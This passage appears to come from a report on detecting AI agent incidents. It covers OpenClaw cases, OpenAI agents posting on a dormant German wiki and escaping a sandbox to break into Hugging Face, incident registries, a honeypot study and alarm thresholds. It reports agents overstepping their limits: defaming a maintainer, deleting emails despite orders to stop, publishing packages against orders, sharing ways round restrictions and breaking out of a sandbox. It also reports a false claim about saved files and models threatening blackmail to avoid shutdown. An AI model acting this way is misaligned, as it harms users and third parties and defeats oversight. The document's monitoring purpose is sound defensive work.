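Still, other catalogues support the basic point. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations, while the harm in the wild came mostly from the agents' own decisions. The security company Cyera, which also has an interest in the subject, counted 137 cases of real-world damage in its *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Of these, 65 involved deleted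 data or code, and in almost all of those 65 a coding agent could run destructive commands without asking for confirmation.

Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures without an attacker, by varying the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system and the means of recovery. Replit's agent said it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but an evaluator could easily give an agent a copy of a database, forbid changes, make some queries return nothing and see what it does.

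Only five of the 92 failures without an attacker did no harm. Agents probably come close to causing harm far more often than they cause it, but users have little reason to publicise a mistake that they caught in time. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also don't reveal how any safeguard performed. The registry is therefore of little use for tracking near misses.

### One day or five months

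Kumar and colleagues give the dates, some of them imprecise, when events became public, but not when they happened. These dates are not enough to calculate a typical delay between an event and its disclosure, but the two cases from 2025 show how much the delay can vary.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the Replit deletion to 18 July 2025, and the OECD's entry has the same date. Lemkin was posting on X about his experience as it happened, and by 19 July he had written that the data were back.

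Aim Security found the Copilot flaw in January 2025, but the public learned of it only on 11 June. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim waited to disclose the flaw until the repair was complete. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved an identifier on 9 April, two months before it published the entry. Aim's co-founder told Goldman that five months was unusually long, but some delay is deliberate, because early publication would let attackers learn how to exploit the flaw.

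Vulnerability disclosures make up 41% of the registry, so much of its material may reach the public only after the vendor has dealt with the problem. Such reports come too late to warn users of the original product, but they may still help others. Aim's researchers thought that the weakness behind the Copilot flaw, the mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data, could affect many other agents. If attackers later exploit a disclosed flaw, the attack can have its own record in the registry if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. Researchers could then link the disclosure to the attack and use such pairs to measure how often a demonstration precedes real harm, and by how long.

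## Open-source agents as a population to watch

The collections described so far gather cases from wherever they become public, whereas a sentinel network would watch a chosen population. Open-source agents are an obvious candidate, because anyone can read their code and many work in public places such as GitHub. The best known, OpenClaw, became popular within weeks in early 2026 and soon caused trouble. But its failures would give early warning about agents in general only if they came before similar failures in commercial products, or at least rose and fell with them. There is no good evidence so far that they do.

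### What OpenClaw is and who runs it

OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model act through its owner's computer and online accounts. It doesn't include a model. The owner connects it to a commercial model or to one that runs locally, and can switch between several. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, earlier called it Clawdbot and Moltbot. It went viral after its launch on 29 January 2026, according to a CSO Online article copied on longform.social. (The November 2025 release that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list was presumably an earlier version.)

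An owner can download OpenClaw with a single command from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The owner then links it to a model and to services such as email or WhatsApp, and can give it instructions by chat message. A text file named SOUL.md describes the personality and principles the agent should adopt, and the default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The agent keeps notes between sessions and can set itself reminders, so it may start work without a new instruction. Owners can also install plug-ins, called "skills", from the ClawHub marketplace.

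OpenClaw can reach its owner's chat services, email and local files, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Malicious packages flood OpenClaw registry in malware campaign*. The article also reports that security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public. The security team Unit 42 points out that a skill acts with the agent's full authority. A malicious skill can therefore use the owner's files, command line and stored passwords without exploiting any software flaw.

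Nobody has a register of OpenClaw owners, because running it on one's own machine requires no sign-up. In February 2026 it had about 720,000 downloads a week, and its code repository drew two million visitors in one week, according to Briefly's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines*. These figures come from a period of intense publicity, and newer ones are hard to find. Known owners include hobbyists, programmers and a research director at Meta. Suspected China-linked hackers used OpenClaw to break into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page.

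### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, is downloaded about 130 million times a month. On 10 February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed a code contribution from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, and the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change. The contribution offered a minor speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026).

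The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post in the GitHub discussion, where other maintainers replied. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the episode as an attempt to bully code into widely used software, and knew of no earlier case outside a laboratory.

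At first it was unclear whether an agent had done this. The Register warned in a story, now in the AI Incident Database as *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), that the owner might have written or ordered the attack. The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their statement in a fourth post, which is in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

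The owner had set the agent up on a virtual machine with its own accounts and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders and write a blog. After that, the owner mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as one telling it to answer people without asking first. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down and to champion free speech. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others may be the agent's own edits. The owner could not say when two of the most relevant lines had appeared.

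Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the owner directed it and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, based partly on public records. Shambaugh used GitHub's activity logs to show that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out an order from the owner, who could message the agent at any time.

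The case also became public very quickly, because the harmful act was itself a publication.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes the attack | 11 February | 0 |
| Willison links to Shambaugh's account of it | 12 February | 1 |
| Someone writes the X post that the Observatory later used | 12 February | 1 |
| The owner comes forward | about 17 February | 6 |
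| Editors create the AI Incident Database entry | before 18 June | at most 127 |

The date of the X post comes from its ID number, which encodes the time of posting. The last row is only an upper limit because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) gives the date of the attack but not the date when editors created the entry. Entry 1542 dates from 18 June, so entry 1373 must be older if the editors number entries in order. The OECD's monitor appears to have no entry for the case. The Loss of Control Observatory gave the case its highest score of the winter.

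Ars Technica retracted its story about the attack because its reporter had used AI that made up quotations from Shambaugh. The AI Incident Database recorded the retraction as a separate incident, and Shambaugh found that some readers thought the retraction cast doubt on the attack itself.

### The deleted emails

The owner in the second case was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing without approval. The agent followed these instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). When Yue connected the main inbox, the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

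In the screenshots that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one meant to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue had to run to the computer and end all the processes by hand. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later acknowledged that it had violated the instruction.

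Yue attributed the failure to compaction, in which an agent's software shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can handle. The main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost. That explains why the deletions began, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. The screenshots don't show whether the model ignored those orders or received them too late.

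Yue's post was on X by 23 February, and Willison quoted it the same day. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) has the same date. Editors created the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) on 18 June, 115 days later. According to the OECD's entry, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails. A case definition that required actual loss would count the event in the first database but perhaps not in the second.

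### Packages on the live npm registry

The evidence for the third case is much thinner. An OpenClaw agent suggested publishing "dummy test packages" on npm for educational purposes, obtained its user's credentials, and then published malicious packages on the live registry, where anyone could have downloaded them. It carried on after it was told to stop. The user couldn't remove the packages because the agent had caused problems with the account's two-factor authentication.

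The only public account appears to be an X post from 6 March 2026, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues list among their examples. The post shows an email exchange with an expert on open-source malware rather than a transcript of the agent's session, but they made an exception and included it because the exchange looked authentic. The post names neither the packages nor the model. In disease surveillance this would count as a suspected case, although npm could probably confirm it from its upload records.

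Other npm incidents from those weeks look similar but had human attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on 17 February someone used a stolen access token to publish a tampered update of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking. The Hacker News (2026) also reported that on 3 March an attacker uploaded a fake OpenClaw installer that steals passwords. A search for "OpenClaw" and "npm" would return all three events, but the agent itself did the damage only in the first.

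### Failures of the model and of the software around it

An agent consists of a model and the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Whether a failure in OpenClaw is relevant to commercial products depends largely on which of the two caused it. A model's behavioral flaws can reappear in any product that uses it, whereas a fault in OpenClaw's own code affects only OpenClaw and programs with a similar design.

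Yue's lost instruction looks like a failure of the software. Storing such instructions where compaction can't remove them would fix it, whichever model is in use. Commercial agents also have to shorten long conversations, so their developers could check for the same weakness. The model may also be partly at fault, since a better one might have noticed that deleting hundreds of emails needed confirmation.

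When a gym member's agent removed a stranger from a waiting list, the behavior seems to have come from the model. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and was testing a security flaw it had found in the booking system. Nothing in the published description suggests that the surrounding software lost an instruction. A closed product built on the same model might do the same with the same access.

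The matplotlib attack can't be attributed to a particular model. The owner used several models from several companies, partly so that no company would see everything the agent did, and nobody has said which one wrote the post. The altered SOUL.md also contributed to the attack. Using models from several companies also limits developers' own monitoring, because each company would have had only part of the conversation in its logs.

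An experiment could often show whether the model or OpenClaw caused a failure. Researchers would run the same task many times with two models, testing each in both OpenClaw and a commercial agent. If only one model failed, and did so in both agents, its developer should know about it. If both models failed in OpenClaw but neither failed in the commercial agent, the fault would lie in OpenClaw. For the inbox case, researchers would need only a large set of fake emails and an instruction not to delete any.

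### Why watch them, and why not

Users adopted OpenClaw quickly and gave it wide permissions. The attack on Shambaugh came 13 days after the January launch. An agent that runs for days with its own accounts has more chances to do something unexpected than an assistant that waits for approval at each step, so rare failures should appear sooner among the same number of users. OpenClaw also has few limits that users can't remove.

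Investigators can learn a lot about an open-source agent without anyone's permission. Shambaugh published the agent's activity data for others to download and compared its SOUL.md line by line with the default. When the offending post disappeared from the website, a copy remained in the project's GitHub history. With a closed commercial agent, outsiders usually have only a screenshot and whatever the company chooses to say.

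Owners of open-source agents are not typical users, and some of them want something dramatic to happen. Rathbun's owner called the project a social experiment and left the agent running for six days after the attack. A company that used agents to process invoices would have reason to stop one much sooner. Owners also rewrite the personality file, SOUL.md, so two OpenClaw agents with the same model may behave differently. A rise in incidents could mean only that a provocative version of the file had become popular.

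Staged stories are another problem. Within two hours of the Rathbun story spreading on the forum Hacker News, someone created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent. Shambaugh suspects opportunists rather than the owner, but such tokens give people a financial reason to invent similar stories. He also cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If that is roughly right, Moltbook posts are nearly useless as cases without further checks.

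Safeguards also differ. A commercial vendor can add a confirmation step or withdraw a feature for all its customers within a day, but an OpenClaw owner may run an old version for months. A failure could therefore persist in open-source agents after it had disappeared from commercial ones, and the count for OpenClaw would then overstate the danger from commercial agents. It would still be a fair measure of the danger from OpenClaw, which matters in itself because no company can switch these agents off.

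### Who would notice

Software maintainers are well placed to report what agents do to people other than their owners. They read each contribution, the discussion is public, and they have no reason to protect the agent's owner. They can also report that nothing happened, as sentinel clinics do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, told The Register that he had dealt with low-quality AI bug reports for two years but couldn't recall one that led to a personal attack. He added that humans had probably forwarded most of those reports, and that he might not recognise when an argument came from an agent. A monthly form recording the number of contributions from apparent agents and the number of hostile reactions to rejection would replace such recollections with counts.

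Package registries hold complete records of uploads, and security companies already scan them. The fake installer went up on 3 March, and the security company JFrog described it on 8 March in *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026), when it had 178 downloads and was still available. The tampered Cline update stayed online for eight hours. On ClawHub, the first wave of malicious skills appeared between 27 and 29 January, and Koi Security had checked the whole marketplace by 2 February, according to Secure Blink. These delays are much shorter than the 115 days for Yue's emails in the AI Incident Database.

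This speed depends on what the scanners look for. They detect code that steals passwords but would miss a harmless package that an agent published against orders. Registries also can't tell from an account and a file whether a person or an agent published the package. For them to know, agents would have to identify themselves or registries would have to ask. GitHub already lets people set up "machine accounts" if they accept responsibility for what the accounts do, but The Register got no answer from the email address attached to Rathbun's account.

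Forum moderators might spot accounts that post at regular intervals around the clock, as Rathbun's did, and could count them even without identifying their owners. Moltbook asked only for an unverified X account, so its moderators would know little about the owners.

None of these groups would have seen Yue's emails disappear. When an agent harms only its owner, the owner is the only witness. This case became known because Yue, an expert with a large audience, chose to post about it. Maintainers and registries can cover harm to third parties, but tracking private losses would require a panel of owners who agree to report regularly.

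### What to divide by

The AI Incident Database links only five incidents to OpenClaw. In two of them, human attackers misused the software or its marketplace. In the other three, an agent overstepped. Because the database is incomplete, three incidents among hundreds of thousands of computers don't establish that the rate is low. Even with better counts, estimating the rate would require a denominator, and each available one is misleading in some way.

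| Possible denominator | Known figure | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | About 720,000 a week (February 2026) | Updates, automated builds, repeat and unwanted installations |
| Visitors to the repository | 2 million in one week | Curiosity and news coverage |
| Active installations | "Hundreds of thousands" of computers, according to Shambaugh | Rough estimate; says nothing about how long each agent runs |
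| Skills on ClawHub | 2,857 at the start of February | Counts plug-ins, not use |
| Agent-written code contributions | No total | Agents that pass as people, and people who paste in AI output |

The Cline attack shows how a single event can affect downloads. About 4,000 people downloaded the tampered update, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), and each installation could have fetched a copy of OpenClaw. Those copies would be only 0.6% of a normal week's downloads but, if downloads were spread evenly, about 12% of the 34,000 expected in those eight hours. A system that calculated daily rates would therefore show a sudden rise in use that nobody had chosen.

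ClawHub is the only place where someone has examined every item. Koi Security found that 341 of its 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious. Bitdefender, another security company, found a share of about 17% among the skills it analysed in the first weeks. A complete audit is a better basis for a rate than a selection, but 335 of the 341 malicious skills belonged to one campaign, so they represent at most seven independent events.

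For harm to maintainers, the best denominator is probably the number of agent contributions that a fixed group of projects rejects, because each rejection is an occasion on which the harm can occur. Suppose, as an invented example, that the group rejects 3,000 in a year and has no attacks. The true rate is then probably below one in 1,000, since a higher rate would produce at least one attack in at least 95% of such years. With a single attack, the estimate would be one in 3,000, but the plausible range would be from about one in 540 to one in 118,000. A group of this size could therefore detect a change from rare attacks to common ones, but not a doubling of a very low rate.

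The total would cover only coding agents that maintainers recognise as agents. Rathbun was easy to identify because its profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw. If agents became harder to tell from people, the recorded number of agent contributions could fall even while the true number rose.

### Did any failure appear there first?

The record contains no clear case of a failure that appeared first in open-source agents and later in commercial ones. Deletion against orders appeared in a commercial agent first. Replit's agent, which Kumar and colleagues use as an example, deleted a live database in July 2025, seven months before OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files after the OpenClaw incident, in July 2026, but the Replit case had already shown that this could happen.

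Other failures appeared in both groups at about the same time. Among the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected between October and March, a Gemini agent that was supposed only to make plans started a second agent with permission to change files. Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a website's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Both agents came from large developers, and the incidents happened in the same winter as OpenClaw's.

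One pair of events comes closer to showing that one kind of agent leads the other. On 6 March, eleven days after Yue's post, a user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding agent had twice claimed to have saved files that existed only in its working memory, and that compaction then erased them. Both users lost something because of compaction, but Yue's agent lost an instruction, while the coding agent gave a false report about its work. Eleven days is also far too short to establish a lead.

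The matplotlib attack on Shambaugh remains the best candidate for a harm that appeared first among open-source agents, and no commercial agent is known to have done the same since. Similar behavior had already appeared in Anthropic's tests in 2025, when models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived, but the matplotlib attack showed that a milder form of pressure could occur outside a test.

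A fair comparison would list types of failure in advance and record the date of the first confirmed case of each in open-source and in commercial agents. If neither group tended to fail first, open-source agents would come first about half the time. Coming first in eight of ten types would not be quite enough to rule out luck, since chance alone would produce eight or more 5.5% of the time, but it would produce nine or more only about 1% of the time. The comparison would need to use the dates when the failures happened. OpenClaw's failures often become public within a day, while a company may keep its own confidential for months, so comparing publication dates would make open-source agents look like an early warning even if both groups had failed on the same day.

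## The dormant wiki filled by OpenAI's agents

OpenClaw's best-known failures became public within a day or so. A much larger incident involving OpenAI's own agents took 103 days to become public, although it happened on DSEwiki, an open wiki (a website that visitors can edit) for German-speaking software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and agents made roughly 17,000 more between late May and early July 2026. Even a handful of edits is unusual on a site that quiet, so quiet sites may be good places to watch for agents.

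### What the agents were doing

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, published the evidence in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they had looked for other traces of agents on the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis.

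The agents seem to have been taking a web research test with several rounds of timed questions. They posted answers and links for one another, and some tried to predict the next questions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they used more than 3,700 names. They also shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and when a moderator deleted their pages, they made backup copies.

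| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the first DSEwiki edit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different wiki | −13 |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DSEwiki | 0 |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts deleting | 9 |
| 16 June | A week with about 13,000 edits begins | 23 |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network appear | 28 |
| 22 June | The editing stops | 29 |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic | 38–39 |
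| Late August | Von Arx and Byrd find the pages | about 95 |
| 4 September | The report and the first news story appear | 103 |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident | 104 |

Published counts of the edits differ. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) gives a total of more than 15,000. SiliconANGLE reports about 17,000 edits to DSEwiki and 18,000 across all the sites in the report. US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote of "nearly 20,000" in a letter to OpenAI. Von Arx and colleagues released their data, so anyone can recount the edits.

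### Who noticed, and when OpenAI knew

DSEwiki's moderator noticed the posts on the ninth day and reasonably treated them as spam. The moderator had detected the incident three months before the public heard of it, but had no obvious person to tell, and the information went no further.

OpenAI has not said when it found out. The best evidence is the wiki's public logs, which show addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network first visiting on 21 June, browsing as a person would. The edits stopped the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers concluded employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing makes it unlikely that the test was going to end on 22 June anyway.

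Other evidence is vaguer. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which could mean June or August. In his reply to a letter OpenAI sent on 31 August, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, quoted a footnote that mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". The footnote may refer to the wiki, but OpenAI did not describe those activities. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki, but has not confirmed when.

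OpenAI's public statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, also implies that the company knew about the episode earlier. OpenAI says it had seen the episode as misalignment of a kind it had already made public, which reads like a decision made before the story broke. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had known before Reuters sought comment, the company did not reply in time for publication, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

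The logs don't support the stronger claim in TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* that OpenAI's monitoring missed the activity altogether. An internal alert may have led OpenAI's staff to the wiki on 21 June. If so, the alert came four weeks after the first post. Blumenthal (2026) asked the company to explain how it had failed to notice the posts for so long.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

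OpenAI confirmed in its statement that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" and that it regards this as misalignment. The statement doesn't give the number of edits, agents or sites, or the dates of the activity, so every figure in the table above comes from the wiki's records and the people who analysed them. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents, which it published on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

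The acknowledgement matters most for attribution, because the earlier evidence of OpenAI's involvement was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses, but so do many other companies. In polio surveillance terms, the acknowledgement on 5 September changed the edits from a probable case to a confirmed one.

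### How unusual are three edits in a day?

DSEwiki had 20 edits in ten years, or about 0.0055 a day. The flu network's rule for setting a baseline, the mean plus two standard deviations, doesn't work for numbers this small. If edits arrived independently, the standard deviation would be about 0.074 and the threshold would be 0.15 edits a day, so every edit would set off the alarm, about twice a year.

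It is better to start from the number of false alarms that someone is willing to investigate. For independent events with an average of λ a day, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of three or more on the same day:

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ λ³/6 = 0.0055³/6 ≈ 0.00000003

That is about 3 days in every 100 million, or one false alarm in roughly 100,000 years. The estimate of λ is uncertain because it rests on only 20 edits. But even if the true average were 31 edits in ten years, near the upper end of the plausible range, there would be one false alarm in about 27,000 years, which makes no practical difference.

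The assumption that edits are independent matters far more, because people often make several in a row. Someone who corrects a paragraph often saves it, spots a typo and saves it again. One visitor can make five edits in ten minutes and then never return. A spammer may post the same advertisement on a dozen pages.

An invented example shows how much this changes the result. Suppose the 20 edits came from six visits on different days, and after each edit the visitor had a 70% chance of making another. The average visit then has 3.3 edits, which matches the total of 20. The probability that a visit reaches at least *k* edits is 0.7^(k−1), and with 0.6 visits a year the false alarms are as follows.

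| Edits in a day needed for an alarm | One false alarm every: independent edits | One false alarm every: edits in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 183 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 100,000 years | 3.4 years |
| 11 | practically never | 59 years |

A threshold of three would still be tolerable for one wiki, but not for a large network. If 1,000 such sites used it, bursts would cause nearly 300 false alarms a year, compared with one a century under the simple formula. Raising the threshold to 11 would reduce them to about 17 a year. The higher threshold would have delayed the alarm on DSEwiki little, if at all, because the agents averaged nearly 1,900 edits a day there in the week from 16 June. Either threshold would have triggered an alarm by then, 80 days before the report came out and quite possibly around the time the moderator noticed.

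Another way to allow for bursts is to count visits instead of edits, treating all edits from one account or address within a day as one visit. In the example, the wiki averages 0.05 visits a month, so three or more in the same month would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 months. Because this rule covers a month instead of a day, it can detect slower activity. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, or about one every three days. A daily threshold of 11 would probably miss this activity. On a site as quiet as DSEwiki, the monthly rule would probably detect it, provided the edits came from several accounts or addresses.

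Visits aren't fully independent either. A link on a popular forum can bring ten people on the same afternoon, and a moderator who deletes spam adds to the edit count. The simplest precaution is to exclude moderators' edits from each site's history, find its busiest day and month, and set the threshold above both. After an alarm, someone should read the posts. On DSEwiki that would have taken minutes, since the agents discussed their test questions openly.

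### The same edits on a busy site

Wikipedia receives 1.9 edits a second, or about 1.15 million a week, according to an older figure in Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia*, a guide to detecting manipulation. The 13,000 edits DSEwiki received in its worst week would have been about 1.1% of that total.

A rise of 1.1% is easy to miss amid ordinary variation. If Wikipedia's daily total had a standard deviation of 5% (an assumption), it would take an extra 16,400 edits a day to trigger an alarm under the flu network's rule, almost nine times the agents' peak. Volunteers might still have noticed 13,000 strange posts by reading them, but 30 would have looked like any other unhelpful edits.

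Busy sites have staff and technical monitoring. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking service and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that the foundation discovered this itself rather than hearing of it from OpenAI. Operators of busy sites may notice agents mainly when they are numerous or disruptive, because millions of requests can slow a server but a few hundred unobtrusive edits would not.

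Even a busy site has quiet places. Stanford's investigators, partly using a script, look for Wikipedia pages with more editing than their subject seems to deserve. They compare the editing with what is normal for that page rather than for Wikipedia as a whole. Monitoring for agents could use the same approach on abandoned drafts, old discussion pages and practice areas, each with its own baseline.

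### What the search for more sites found

Within hours of the September report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more sites. He had given the published data to his own agent and told it to search for the odd names and phrases the first group had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Von Arx and colleagues added ten sites to their own report, and the two lists may overlap.

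Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, many of them unconfirmed, and most have not been traced to any company. Some came from records other than edits, such as Vanderbilt University's public traffic statistics, which showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news page. A surge in requests also stands out on a page that normally gets a few readers a day, so watching page requests might reveal agents that never post anything.

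A search for known phrases is good at finding more of the same agents but tends to miss different ones. An alarm based on the number of edits doesn't depend on wording, so it could detect a group of agents that nobody has seen before. The volunteers' list also can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out the wikis they checked without success or never looked at. A sentinel network would also record the sites where it found nothing.

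In the first version of the report, about 17,000 of the 18,000 posts, or 94%, were on DSEwiki. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why agents settled on this site. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice, so that later agents already knew where to go. This concentration creates another difficulty, because someone watching a random selection of quiet wikis could easily have missed DSEwiki and would have had to rely on the few posts elsewhere. The number of sites a network needs therefore depends on how well its designers can guess which kinds of sites agents prefer.

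Publicity also makes a sentinel site unreliable. After September, journalists, researchers and pranksters all had reasons to visit DSEwiki, so its ten-year baseline no longer applies, and an edit signed "OpenAIResearcher" could now be a joke. A network might do better to keep its list of sites confidential and publish only the totals, at least until an alarm has been investigated.

### Decoys for agents

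Researchers can build a site to attract agents instead of waiting for them to find an existing one. Such a site is a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visitor is at least slightly suspicious. Security researchers have long used honeypots to study human attackers and automated attack programs.

Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, adapted the idea in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They set up a decoy server that seemed open to intruders and added two tests to distinguish AI agents from other attackers. One used hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary program would ignore, and the other used the timing of the replies. In about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents.

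Eight in 8.1 million attempts is about one in a million. If the tests had wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million, they would have produced about eight false positives even with no agents present. The total alone therefore can't establish that agents were attacking the server. That evidence has to come from individual sessions. A session in which the visitor followed a hidden instruction and also replied at a typical speed for a language model is much more convincing than one that passed a single test. The total also can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are in late 2026, when agents are far more capable and widespread.

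A decoy with no legitimate users can still get a lot of background activity. Palisade's server received around 90,000 attempts a day from ordinary attack programs, whereas DSEwiki had one edit every six months. The rates differ because the events being counted differ. Programs constantly try passwords on any server they can reach, but few write paragraphs about statistics questions. A decoy wiki that counted only new text, after filtering out advertisements, might therefore need simpler tests than a decoy server.

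The two kinds of decoy would also attract different agents. An agent that breaks into a server probably has an owner who wants it to attack, while the agents on DSEwiki went beyond a harmless assignment. Palisade's design is a reasonable way to watch for agents sent to attack. An old wiki with real links from other sites may be more useful than a new decoy for catching agents that exceed their assignments, because those agents have to come across the site while doing other work.

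Decoys are well suited to measuring trends because their owners can keep them unchanged. If 50 identical decoys received two visits from agents one month and 20 the next, press coverage and users' posting habits would be unlikely to explain the rise. It could still reflect more agents rather than worse behaviour, since the number of agents browsing the web is unknown. A deliberately tempting decoy also measures how agents respond to temptation, not how often they misbehave on ordinary websites.

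### What quiet sites cannot show

Monitoring public websites would miss agents that stay inside private systems. According to Nolan's article about the wiki, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also exchanged messages, but through a file-sharing service belonging to OpenAI. No outsider could have seen those messages at the time. A sentinel wiki also would not have recorded Replit's agent deleting a customer's database or OpenClaw deleting Yue's emails, since neither agent had any reason to post there.

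If agents didn't identify themselves, a sudden burst of edits would still set off an alarm. But without names, network addresses or an admission by a developer, investigators may be unable to tell whose agents they are, as is already the case for most of the volunteers' 14 sites. If the posts were also few, ordinary in tone and spread over many sites, they might look like human edits and never reach the alarm threshold.

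## The Hugging Face break-in, developers' logs and the duty to report

When agents misbehave inside a company's own systems, the company usually has a log of it, though outsiders may see nothing. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the tests that led to the break-in went ahead. Logs can give earlier and fuller warning than public sources if somebody acts on them or tells others who can. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to report some incidents, but mostly only after serious harm has occurred.

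### Who knew, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents found a way out and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

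| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the agents got into Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get round OpenAI's restrictions and reach the internet; an internal team notices some of this at about that time | −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents | −14 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server | −6 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | −3 |
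| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's internal systems | 0 |
| 13–15 July | Hugging Face detects the break-in | 2–4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it | 5 |
| 19 July | A new security alert reaches OpenAI's staff | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It announced on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the table gives a range of dates. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

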